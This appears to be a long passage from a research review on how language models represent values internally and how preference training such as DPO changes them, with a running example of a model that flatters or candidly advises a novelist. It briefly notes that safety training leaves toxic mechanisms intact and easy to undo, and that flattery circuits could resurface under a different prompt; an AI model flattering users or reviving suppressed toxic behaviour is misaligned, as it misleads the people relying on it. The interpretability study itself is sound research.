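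The asymmetry disappears when the model writes its answers freely. In English, the remainders then give +0.57 and +0.52, each about half of the full effect. These results suggest that a model's unprompted values have more mechanism of their own, separate from what they share with instructed values, than the questionnaire alone would indicate.

Han and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind these directions. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, its output weight, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Han and colleagues selected the neurons whose output weights lie most strongly in the plane of the two directions, whereas ValueLocate selects neurons by when they are active and ignores what they add. They then grouped the selected neurons by whether the output weight came within 30 degrees of the axis the two directions share, or of an axis specific to one of them. Because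 this method ignores when a neuron is active, it could include neurons that are inactive in the relevant conversations. To carry a value in practice, a neuron has to be active at the right time and have an output weight that points in the right direction.

According to automatic descriptions of the selected neurons, some neurons specific to the intrinsic direction for achievement are active on text about personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even where nobody mentions achievement. Neurons specific to the prompted direction for security are more likely to respond to words like "warning" and "threat". This makes it more likely that ValueLocate, which uses descriptions in the prompt, selects both neurons for the value and neurons for the wording. Strengthening the shared neurons often raised the value scores more than strengthening the specific ones.

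The shared axes also reproduce Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions capture 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten axes, and when Han and colleagues compared the arrangement of the axes with the theoretical circle, the four groups of values matched with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. The axes for the difference between intrinsic and prompted expression showed no such pattern. So the shared part seems to represent what the values mean and how they relate, but a model could represent this without applying any of the values.

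Han and colleagues also tested the directions on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. Adding the power direction increased both, and adding the benevolence direction reduced both. This is better evidence that the model applies values, because the benchmark records choices in a game rather than statements about values, and they had not used the games to find the directions. However, they added directions or strengthened neurons but didn't remove either to see whether the model's ordinary replies became less benevolent, so the model may express benevolence in some other way without steering.

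### Switching value neurons off

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, removed neurons. They studied twelve Chinese social values, including patriotism, equality, integrity and the rule of law, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,000 short stories for each value. Each story includes an action that upholds the value and one that violates it, followed by an argument for upholding it.

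They recorded how often each neuron was active on the stories for each value and rescaled these twelve frequencies to add up to 1. If $\hat p_k$ is the result for value $k$, the neuron's entropy is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{12}\hat p_k\log \hat p_k$$

A neuron's entropy is log 12, or about 2.48, if it is equally active for all twelve values, and 0 if it is active for only one. The researchers kept the 1.5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and the lowest 2 percent for Chinese.

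The test used 200 new stories per value, without the argument. The models rated their support for each action as a percentage, first normally and then with the neurons for one value set to zero. If the patriotism neurons matter for patriotism in particular, setting them to zero should reduce support for the patriotic action more than support for the honest or friendly one. This is a good control because each set of neurons serves as a comparison for the others.

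The target value was usually among the four most affected of the twelve, more consistently in Mistral than in Llama-3. This is a lenient criterion, since the target would meet it a third of the time by chance. The neurons for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily, and switching off either set affected the other value too. The overlap makes sense if the neurons track meaning, but it means the sets are not separate mechanisms.

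The largest doubt is whether the neurons respond to values or only to the topics of the stories. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories for each value around two conflicts, such as personal interests against social responsibilities for dedication, and the test stories used the same conflicts. A neuron that responds to offices and overtime could therefore look specific to dedication, and disabling it might reduce the model's support for working late only because the model has trouble reading about work. Hu and colleagues also found that neurons chosen while Llama-3 read finished stories had more effect than neurons chosen while it wrote its own answers. One would expect the opposite if the neurons applied a value to a choice. But the finished stories included an argument for the right action, so they may have given a clearer signal for choosing neurons.

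### From definitions to choices

The objection about topics applies less to directions learned from abstract text. In *BACH-V*, Zhang and colleagues had each model explain sentences that discuss a value in general terms, such as one on how patriotism can unite a diverse population. GPT-4o scored every word in each explanation from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the MLP output at one layer. They did this for ten values in six models.

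The probes were trained only on abstract explanations, but in all six models they also gave higher scores to stories about the matching value, and to reasoning that led to a decision based on it, than to text about other values. An abstract explanation of curiosity shares few words with a story about a treasure hunt, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Steering along the same directions also changed the models' choices between actions, as described earlier.

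However, the probe measures how relevant a text is to curiosity, not whether the text favours it. Extra activity along the direction might make the model treat curiosity as the theme of the story and choose the option that fits. A better test would offer two options that are equally relevant to curiosity, such as children who open a stranger's diary and children who badly want to read it but put it back. Extra activity should shift the model towards opening the diary if the direction makes it value curiosity, but there is no reason to expect a shift if the direction only makes curiosity more prominent.

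### Moral judgement and other kinds of judgement

A component that affects value judgements may have a more general function. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this for moral judgement in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", followed by "is morally". The score is the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

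The important part is the controls, which are pairs about prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, the quality of someone's work, or the use of evidence. They have the same form as the moral pairs, and Liga and colleagues presented all of them to the models with and without the word "morally". Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators mostly agreed.

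For each model, they had already chosen ten attention heads by activation patching on an older set of moral pairs. On the new pairs, they again copied one head's output at a time from the better phrase to the worse one. If $e_h$ is the resulting change in the score for head $h$, its share of the effect is

$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{h'}|}$$

If the ten heads specialised in morality, their share should be larger on the moral pairs than on the other norms. Their share on the moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other norms with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 times without it (0.84 to 0.96). So these heads contribute about as much to judging breaches of other norms, such as a camper's carelessness, as to judging moral wrongs, such as a passer-by's cruelty. Without "morally", their share was just as large on phrases about winning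 or losing a raffle, so they also respond to more than conduct.

A study that compared raw effects instead of shares could have mistakenly reported hundreds of moral heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on the older moral pairs than on neutral pairs about things like the weather, because nearly all effects were larger on the moral pairs.

The models depend partly on the ten heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23 percent of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs with "morally" and 28 percent on the other norms (medians across models). On 400 one-sentence scenarios from the existing ETHICS benchmark, the same replacement removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions. Replacing the output of ten random heads removed only 1 to 3 percent.

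The results were less consistent when the models had to choose between two actions labelled A and B. Removing the ten heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by 24 percent, but the reduction was larger than for each of the 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. Rating an action and choosing one may therefore depend on partly different components. This matters for the novelist because her model has to choose what to tell her rather than rate actions.

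Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the heads. The features that separated moral from neutral prompts mostly detected the word "morally" at the end. They activated almost as much on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a real moral question, and they barely activated when the word was absent. An "honesty feature" found from prompts that contain the word "honest" could easily have the same defect.

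The models represent what kind of norm is at stake. For 81 to 92 percent of the prompts, the kind of norm they rated most probable after "is a matter of" was the one the annotators had chosen. In seven of eight models, removing a direction for the moral category or swapping it for another norm's direction weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 percent and affected other preferences less or not at all. Some neurons in four Llama models also looked specific to morality, and removing them lowered moral preferences by 5 to 9 percent. But these neurons mattered about equally for driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own, so they seem to respond to the situation more than the moral standard.

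Steering also turned out to be a poor test of whether a direction is specific to moral judgement. A direction calculated only from the non-moral norms changed moral judgements in all 14 models. It raised approval of both phrases in a pair, so mocking the child became more acceptable along with comforting it. A researcher who measured only approval of comforting the child might have concluded that steering had made the model kinder.

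### Local or spread out

These studies bear on two separate disagreements, about how many of a model's components an expressed value depends on and about whether those components also serve other purposes.

Su and colleagues have the most direct evidence that expressed values depend on a small number of components, since editing a few dozen neurons moved the scores and editing random ones didn't. But small changes in the right place can have large effects on a process that involves much of the network. Removal experiments better show how much depends on a given part. When Liga and colleagues removed the ten heads, roughly three quarters of the typical preference on phrases with "morally" remained. Backup components may have compensated for some of the loss, but they would then be part of the mechanism too. Zhang and colleagues likewise found signals for their ten values across several middle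 layers, and they list this spread as a limit on what a probe at one layer can detect.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that different values rely on separate neurons, while Liga and colleagues' results suggest that they rely on shared mechanisms. The second result deserves more weight because its controls rule out differences in wording that could explain the first. Liga and colleagues consider their findings compatible with *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers 14 models and locates moral content in directions and features rather than in dedicated components.

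Models most plausibly represent particular values along directions, mostly in the middle layers, which feed into a general mechanism for judging things good or bad. For Schwartz's values, this is still an extrapolation from moral judgement. To test it on honesty, a researcher could remove her candidate components and see whether the novelist's model also gets worse at unrelated advice, such as which of two printers to buy. If it does, she has probably found part of the general mechanism.

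If values share mechanisms, that would count against the version of shard theory in which each value has its own separate mechanism. It wouldn't establish that the model has a single objective, because different values could still become active in different situations and have competing effects on the same heads.

### From a situation to a choice

The table compares what the five studies tested. "New behaviour" means behaviour the researchers did not use to find the components.

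| Study | Unit | Models | Intervention | Necessity tested? | Connections traced? | New behaviour tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | MLP neurons | 4, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | strengthen one side, silence the other | only in combination | no | two other question sets |
| Han and colleagues | directions and MLP neurons | 7, with 1.5 to 32 billion | add directions, strengthen neurons | no | only which neurons write along a direction | dilemmas, games, four other languages |
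| Hu and colleagues | MLP neurons | 4, with 7 or 8 billion | set neurons to zero | yes | no | new stories, but the same conflicts |
| Zhang and colleagues, *BACH-V* | directions in MLP outputs | 6, with 3 to 9 billion | add or subtract directions | no | no | stories and choices, after training on abstract text |
| Liga and colleagues | mainly attention heads | 14, with 1 to 14 billion | copy outputs, replace with averages | yes | only inputs to the heads | benchmark scenarios, choices between two options |

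None of these studies traces the full path from a situation to a choice. Liga and colleagues come closest. They used attribution patching on the connections into their ten heads and found that the signal arrives in roughly equal amounts from the words that differ between the two phrases, from the rest of the phrase and from "is morally". The pattern is the same for moral pairs and for other norms. The final position starts to reflect the preference about halfway through the layers when the prompt omits "morally", and about two thirds of the way through when it includes the word.

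The second half of the path, from the heads to the model's output, is still unknown. The ten heads directly contribute only about 2 percent of the difference between approving and disapproving words, so most of their influence must pass through later components, and Liga and colleagues say they can't tell exactly what a head computes. For the novelist's model, the equivalent would be knowing that some heads read the readers' verdict and the word "ready", but not what they pass on or how it makes "Not yet" more likely. Liga and colleagues also gave all the models, including the instruction-tuned ones, plain text to complete instead of a conversation.

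Path patching from the heads to the later MLP blocks would be a sensible next experiment, and the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues could then show which neurons in those blocks respond. The best task for this would be the choice between options A and B, because the answer is a single token with no word of praise or blame. The experiment would use one of the models that clearly need the heads to make that choice.

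## What preference training changes inside a model

A component for honesty in a finished model could have formed during pretraining, when the model learned to predict huge amounts of text, or during the preference training that came later. Finding the component doesn't show which, so researchers compare the model before and after preference training to see what changed.

### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*,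 give a loss that for a single pair amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. Grouping the terms by model gives a simpler form:

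$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x) - m_{\text{ref}}(x)\,]\big)$$

The bracketed term is the change in the preference margin during training. Suppose the novelist's model starts with a margin of −1 for "Not yet" over "Yes, now". Before training, the term is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the margin to +2, the term becomes 3, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55.

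Nothing in this formula refers to honesty. Any change in the weights that raises the margin on the training pairs lowers the loss, whether it makes the model more candid, blunter or less likely to say "Yes". The margin can rise even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. If "Not yet" drops from 10 percent to 5 percent while "Yes, now" drops from 27 percent to 0.7 percent, the margin goes from about −1 to +2.

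Comparing a model before and after preference training is easier than comparing two unrelated models, because the trained version starts from the original's weights. Neuron 500 in layer 12 of one therefore corresponds to neuron 500 in layer 12 of the other. Researchers can subtract the weights, compare activations on the same text, or patch activations from the trained model into the original and see how much of the new behaviour appears. These comparisons isolate the effect of preference training only if nothing else changed the model in between.

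### Toxic neurons that stayed in place

Lee and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They used GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and trained it with DPO to produce less toxic text. An MLP neuron's input weights $k_i$ determine its activation $m_i$, which scales the output weights $v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream:

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution} = m_i\,v_i$$

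"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose output weights lay close to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons raised the model's scores for swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the original model's toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of one such neuron's output weights at the last layer lowered it to 0.305, and DPO lowered it to 0.208.

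DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' output weights. Every set of parameters compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons were less active because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

Most of that shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. GPT-2's nonlinear function can output slightly negative values, and when a neuron's activation is negative, a change to its output weights shifts the residual stream in the opposite direction. As a hypothetical example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training changes its output weights by −0.001 along some direction, the change adds 0.0001 along that direction. The same change in 40,000 such neurons adds 4.

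Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic machinery without removing it. To test this, they multiplied the input weights $k_i$ of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. Multiplying $k_i$ by ten doesn't change the sign of $k_i\cdot x$ for any input $x$, so the same inputs activate the neurons, only more strongly. Lee and colleagues instead describe the change as enlarging the region of inputs that activates them.

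The reversal shows that the toxic neurons still worked. It is weaker evidence that DPO had reduced toxicity by suppressing those seven neurons, just as editing a fact in one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. A good control would make the same change in the original GPT-2. If toxicity rose just as much there, the change would be adding new toxicity instead of undoing what DPO did.

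### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the account directly in four models. In each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The second column of the table is for the 256 neurons whose output weights lie closest to the toxic direction. The last column, calculated from the paper's toxicity scores, is for all MLP neurons that contributed less along that direction after DPO.

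| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons explain only about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 medium, which is the model Lee and colleagues studied and the one where these neurons matter most. In Llama and Gemma they explain almost none of it.

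Yang and colleagues divide the neurons in the last column into four groups, depending on whether a neuron's output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Every neuron has to fall into one of these groups, so the more important finding is how many neurons are involved. Between 52 and 58 percent of all MLP neurons became less toxic while the rest became more toxic, and the drop in toxicity is the net effect. The percentages above 100 probably arise because patching only the neurons that became less toxic leaves out the ones that became more toxic.

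They also reproduced the effect without DPO. They ranked neurons by how closely their output weights matched the toxic direction, then changed the activations of the top 55 percent by 1 percent each, lowering them for neurons pointing towards toxicity and raising them for those pointing away. (Lowering a negative activation moves it further below zero.) This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text matched reference passages slightly less well. Tiny changes spread across a network can therefore be enough to reduce toxicity, but many other interventions would also reduce it, so the result adds little evidence about how DPO does so.

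Lee and colleagues had already found that DPO's changes were spread over many neurons, so the two papers disagree less than this may suggest. Lee and colleagues thought the changes worked by keeping the toxic neurons' activations low, whereas Yang and colleagues think the changes' combined effect is mostly to reduce toxicity directly. In both accounts, the model's original mechanisms for producing toxic text remain in place, which may help explain why people can so easily undo safety training.

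Both also rely on one toxic direction, which may make the results look neater than they are. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons looked toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the groups no longer made sense. The training data add to this problem because Lee and colleagues generated the toxic half of each pair by using their probe to push GPT-2 towards toxicity. The direction they later measured therefore partly defined the contrast DPO learned from. Human judgements about candour wouldn't match a single probe so closely.

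If candour training works the same way, the novelist's model would still have its flattery neurons, and the strongest of them would explain little of why it now answers "Not yet". To explain that answer, a researcher would have to add up small changes across most of the network.

### An effect placed at layer 8

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using 80 preference pairs from an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless replies, he compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version by patching activations from the tuned model into the original, one layer at a time, and measuring the change in the preference margin. The gain was concentrated in the middle layers, especially layer 8 of 16, and he concluded that human preferences are encoded in a small part of the network.

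The paper is unclear about how its tuned model was trained. The text describes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, but the caption of the main figure labels the model "DPO". Either way, the instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow instructions and to write in the format of a conversation. Patching transfers these changes too, so a gain at layer 8 may have little to do with preferences.

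His regression is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. It uses LASSO, a method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the gain from how much the two models' activations differ at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But the coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others. The difference between the models is usually similar at neighbouring layers because the residual stream carries changes forward, so the zero coefficients don't show that the other layers are irrelevant.

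In another experiment, he patched only the four strongest components of the tuned activations and got the full effect. He reports in the text that these components contain about 15 percent of the variance, but the accompanying table lists a variance ratio of 0.986, for layer 9. (The layer label may only be a numbering slip, since layer 8 is the ninth layer if one counts from zero.) The discrepancy in variance matters much more, because reproducing the effect with 15 percent of the variance would be striking, whereas with 98.6 percent he would have patched in nearly the whole activation, and the effect would be expected.

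The size of the effect raises a further doubt. The table gives an average gain of about 160, apparently in log-probability summed over whole replies, and damage to the model could produce a gain that large. For example, if a patch lowers every token's log-probability by 1, and the preferred reply has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 260, the margin rises by 160 even though the model has learned nothing about which reply is better. Chaudhury's control with randomised activations is a useful check for damage, but pairs of equal length would rule out this explanation more directly.

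Even a clean peak at layer 8 wouldn't mean that layer 8 contains the preference. If he replaced the whole residual stream at that layer, as "hidden states" usually implies, the patched model runs the tuned model's layers up to that point and the original's layers after it. Patching the last layer should then give nearly the tuned model's own margin. But he reports little effect in late layers, so the mixture at layer 8 seems to have a larger margin for the chosen replies than the tuned model does. That would be odd if patching only transferred what the tuned model had learned.

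Preference training could still have a compact effect. Lee and colleagues found a shift that lay largely along one direction in the residual stream, even though thousands of neurons contributed to it. A change can therefore be spread widely over the weights and still be simple in the activations. But Chaudhury's evidence, from 80 pairs and one pair of models, doesn't establish where in the network to look for a compact effect, and he cautions that other models and datasets may give different results.

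### Six algorithms and three model families

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, asked whether the training algorithm makes a difference. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families, using six algorithms:

- PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF;
- GRPO, which scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt;
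- DPO;
- SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no frozen copy of the original model;
- ORPO, which combines a preference penalty with supervised fine-tuning;
- KTO, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad.

One study trained a linear probe at each layer to tell preferred from rejected replies by the difference in their activations at the last token. The probes were most accurate after KTO, followed by GRPO. PPO and SimPO barely changed their accuracy, and DPO and ORPO reduced it in Llama and Qwen.

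They then used crosscoders, which describe two models with one shared set of features. Each feature has one direction for the original model, $W_b$, and one for the trained model, $W_a$. The trained model's share of the feature is

$$\rho = \frac{\|W_a\|}{\|W_b\|+\|W_a\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. The angle between the two directions shows whether training rotated the feature. Most of the original features remained after training with every algorithm, but DPO rotated many of the shared features and ORPO weakened many of them.

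Lower probe accuracy doesn't mean that a model follows preferences less, so these results don't show which algorithm best teaches a model human preferences. DPO can raise the margin for "Not yet" while making preferred and rejected replies harder for a linear probe to separate. Sinha and colleagues say they did no ablation or patching, so their results also don't show which components produce the trained behaviour.

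The ORPO results also have a simpler explanation, at least in part, which is that the models lost general ability. After ORPO, Llama's score on a general test of conversation and reasoning fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. The scores after the other five algorithms stayed within about 0.3 of the starting model's. A model that has lost so much general ability will look different inside regardless of what it has learned about preferences.

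Some details of the sparse autoencoder analysis are inconsistent. The paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 features but discusses features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132. It also reports that ORPO lowered one feature's median activation by 400 percent, which is impossible if activations can't be negative, as is usual for such features. The analysis follows only one feature per model family, so it would reveal little about preferences in general even without these problems.

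The differences between model families are probably the most useful result. ORPO strongly suppressed the chosen feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, where GRPO reduced it at one layer instead. An explanation of how DPO made one model more candid therefore may not apply to another. The "base" models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment shows only what further training adds. The algorithms also needed different versions of the dataset, so some of the differences between their effects may come from the data.

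### Components that push in opposite directions

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues did intervene on components. A Residual Competition Map records how much each component raises or lowers a preference score $C$ on a given input $x$:

$$\Delta_i(x) = C(\text{model};x) - C(\text{model with component } i \text{ set to zero};x)$$

A positive number means that the component supports the preferred behaviour, and a negative number means that it opposes it.

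Their main task uses passages that contradict what a model has memorised. In one passage, the company Kering owns Arsenal football club, and the preferred answer is "Kering". They tested the 32 attention layers of Llama-3-8B on 300 such inputs. On 283 of them, at least one layer raised the preferred answer's margin by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. The model answered "Kering" on the Arsenal question even though one layer lowered that answer's margin by 6.8.

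The effect of many layers varies with the input. Layer 14, for example, raised the margin by more than 0.5 on 40 percent of inputs and lowered it by more than 0.5 on 29 percent. Its average effect was close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have ignored it.

DPO changed the effects substantially, by 1.0 on average, and reversed the sign of the average effect in eight layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO can weaken opposing effects without necessarily removing them. After DPO, 11 layers still had a negative average effect, and for eight of these the confidence interval lay entirely below zero. Before DPO, in what appears to be the same scan, only four layers had intervals entirely below zero. DPO therefore seems to have created opposing effects in some layers, even though the model followed the passages much more often afterward. Its answers contained the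 preferred answer 89 percent of the time, up from 59 percent.

They found a similar mixture in summaries of Reddit posts, where 289 of 300 inputs had effects in both directions, but only 28 did in the task on film review sentiment. The thresholds are in different units for each task, so these counts aren't directly comparable. Some of the effects may also have little to do with preferences. When they removed one attention head that opposed the preferred answers, the model repeated the passage's claim that Edgar Allan Poe's genre was dance music. The head may simply have helped the model retrieve what it had learned about Poe.

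None of these tasks involves a value such as honesty, and in the first, a component that recalls a true fact even counts as opposing the preference. The same kind of map would still suit the novelist's case well, with candour as the preference. If flattery and candour compete in her model, training could make "Not yet" the usual answer while leaving strong components for flattery in place. A different prompt, such as one that mentions a dying parent who wants to see the book published, might then make the model flatter her again.

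### Following the change during training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show the order in which things changed. Developers often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training, but a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would learn a different set of features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together. Each feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, so they could measure the change in its average activation by subtracting the original model's value from the last checkpoint's.

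One study examined reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where rewards were based on correct answers instead of human preferences. Across 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the change occurred in about ten features near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. Those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem.

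The training had largely taught the model to put its answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both correct and in that format rose from 5 to 17.5 percent, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Steering the original model by adding the strengthened features raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2 percent. This is slightly more than the full gain from training, although the abstract says steering recovers around 80 percent of it. About 86 percent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

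Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30 to 41 percent. Du and colleagues also identified features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement, so steering with these features couldn't replace whatever computation they belong to.

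Preference training could easily start in the same superficial way. If raters liked candid replies that opened with a short verdict, the novelist's model might first learn to open with a short verdict. Its honesty score could rise well before it became any more willing to deliver bad news. The researcher would see this across checkpoints if they also tested honest replies that open with praise.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) measured how much and when the values that models express change during post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They also tried to separate the effects of the data from those of the algorithm. Using a synthetic dataset with controllable values, they found that different preference algorithms led models to express different values even when the preference data stayed the same.

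So the raters' choices alone don't determine what a model comes to value. Researchers searching for a value also need to know when the model learned it. If a model became honest during supervised fine-tuning, comparing it before and after DPO would miss that change, and any difference found would be something else. Researchers should therefore measure honesty at every stage first, then compare the checkpoints before and after the largest change.

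### New machinery or a new balance

Most of the evidence here suggests that preference training changes how strongly existing circuits act rather than building new ones. DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons almost untouched, and both versions of each model shared most of the features in Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders. Du and colleagues looked at 29 mathematics problems that a Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once.

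That last result is suggestive, but a model given 64 attempts might stumble on a correct answer without having a reliable way to find it, and training could then build one. The gains from longer training fit this explanation better than the idea that training only changes formatting. The small changes that DPO makes may also partly reflect how people use it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model encourages many tiny adjustments, so training with a weaker penalty, or for much longer, might build more.

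Preference training seems more likely to increase candour by rebalancing mechanisms the model already has than by creating new ones. Pretraining text contains plenty of frank book reviews and polite praise, so a model has probably learned to produce both before preference training begins. A researcher could check this by identifying the components that produce "Not yet" in the trained model and patching the same components in the original. If they already carry the readers' verdict in the original, but too weakly to decide the answer, training has strengthened an existing mechanism. If they don't carry it, and strengthening them doesn't make the original more candid, training has probably built something new or connected existing parts in a new way.

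### Connecting training examples to a circuit

A circuit that appears only after preference training may not come from the examples one would expect. Suppose a model used by a novelist became franker after training on 50,000 preference pairs, 2,000 of which rewarded candour in code review. To show that those 2,000 pairs produced a particular circuit, a researcher would have to change the training as well as inspect the trained model.

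Checkpoints provide the evidence that is easiest to gather. If the circuit's effect on the reply starts to grow when the code review pairs appear in training, those pairs may be the cause. Other pairs appear at the same time, though, so the researcher should train again with the code review pairs moved to a different point. If they are responsible, the growth should move with them.

Data attribution estimates the influence of single examples without retraining. One training step on an example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_z$, so for a small step the change in the honesty margin is approximately

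$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_z$$

Adding this up over the steps that used $z$ gives the example's estimated contribution to the behaviour, but doesn't show how the example affected the circuit. To find which examples made the circuit more active, the researcher can replace $m$ with the circuit's activity on the novelist's prompt. Counting only changes to the circuit's own weights would be a mistake. In GPT-2, DPO made the toxic neurons less active by changing weights in earlier layers, so such a count would have found almost nothing.

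These estimates assume that an example's effects on later training steps don't matter much, so the best check is to retrain the model without the 2,000 code review pairs. The researcher should also retrain it without 2,000 random pairs, and repeat both runs with several random seeds, since two runs on identical data can differ. If the circuit's effect disappears only when the code review pairs are missing, those pairs were necessary for it. If the effect survives, other examples may also be able to produce it, much as a backup head takes over when researchers remove the main one. She would then have to remove those examples as well.

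Retraining can also test the suspected parts of the network. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if training updated only the weights that produce the unwanted text, but left the question open. The opposite experiment freezes those weights and trains the rest. If the model becomes just as candid, learning candour didn't require changing the frozen weights. They could still matter, because a frozen component can receive different inputs. Freezing GPT-2's toxic neurons during DPO would probably have made little difference, since DPO hardly changed their weights.

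Zhang and colleagues came close to the first of these experiments. They froze all of a model's weights and trained only small adjustments to the outputs of a few attention heads, adding at most 16,384 parameters. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 62 percent of the time, up from 44 percent before training and equal to the result for DPO. Across the models they tested on summaries and conflicting facts, training heads chosen with their maps worked better than training random heads.

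Adjusting a few well-chosen places can therefore be enough to change a preference, but DPO may have made its changes elsewhere. In Llama-3-8B, one version of these adjustments raised the share of answers containing the right name to 82 percent, compared with 89 percent for DPO. But the adjusted model never gave the name alone, as the task's stricter measure required, while the DPO model did so 44 percent of the time. If the novelist's researcher trains a few heads and gets "Not yet" as often as with DPO, she should compare the rest of the replies before concluding that both methods taught the model the same thing.

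## Signals that predict reward, and preferences learned from context

Preference training changes a model's weights so that its replies earn more reward. A model may also contain signals that predict reward, and it may learn a particular user's preferences from context while its weights stay fixed. Researchers who find either could easily mistake it for the model's own values.

### Expected reward and the temporal-difference error

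If a model earns 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward from any point onward is the probability that it will end up with the right answer:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid s_t\,]$$

The state $s_t$ is the problem together with everything the model has written so far. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in this expectation after one more step:

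$$\delta_t=V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

At the last step, the actual reward takes the place of $V(s_t)$. (The full formula also adds any reward that arrives along the way and discounts later reward.) Suppose the model starts with an even chance of success and takes three steps:

| Step | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds a useful substitution | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
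| drops a minus sign | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
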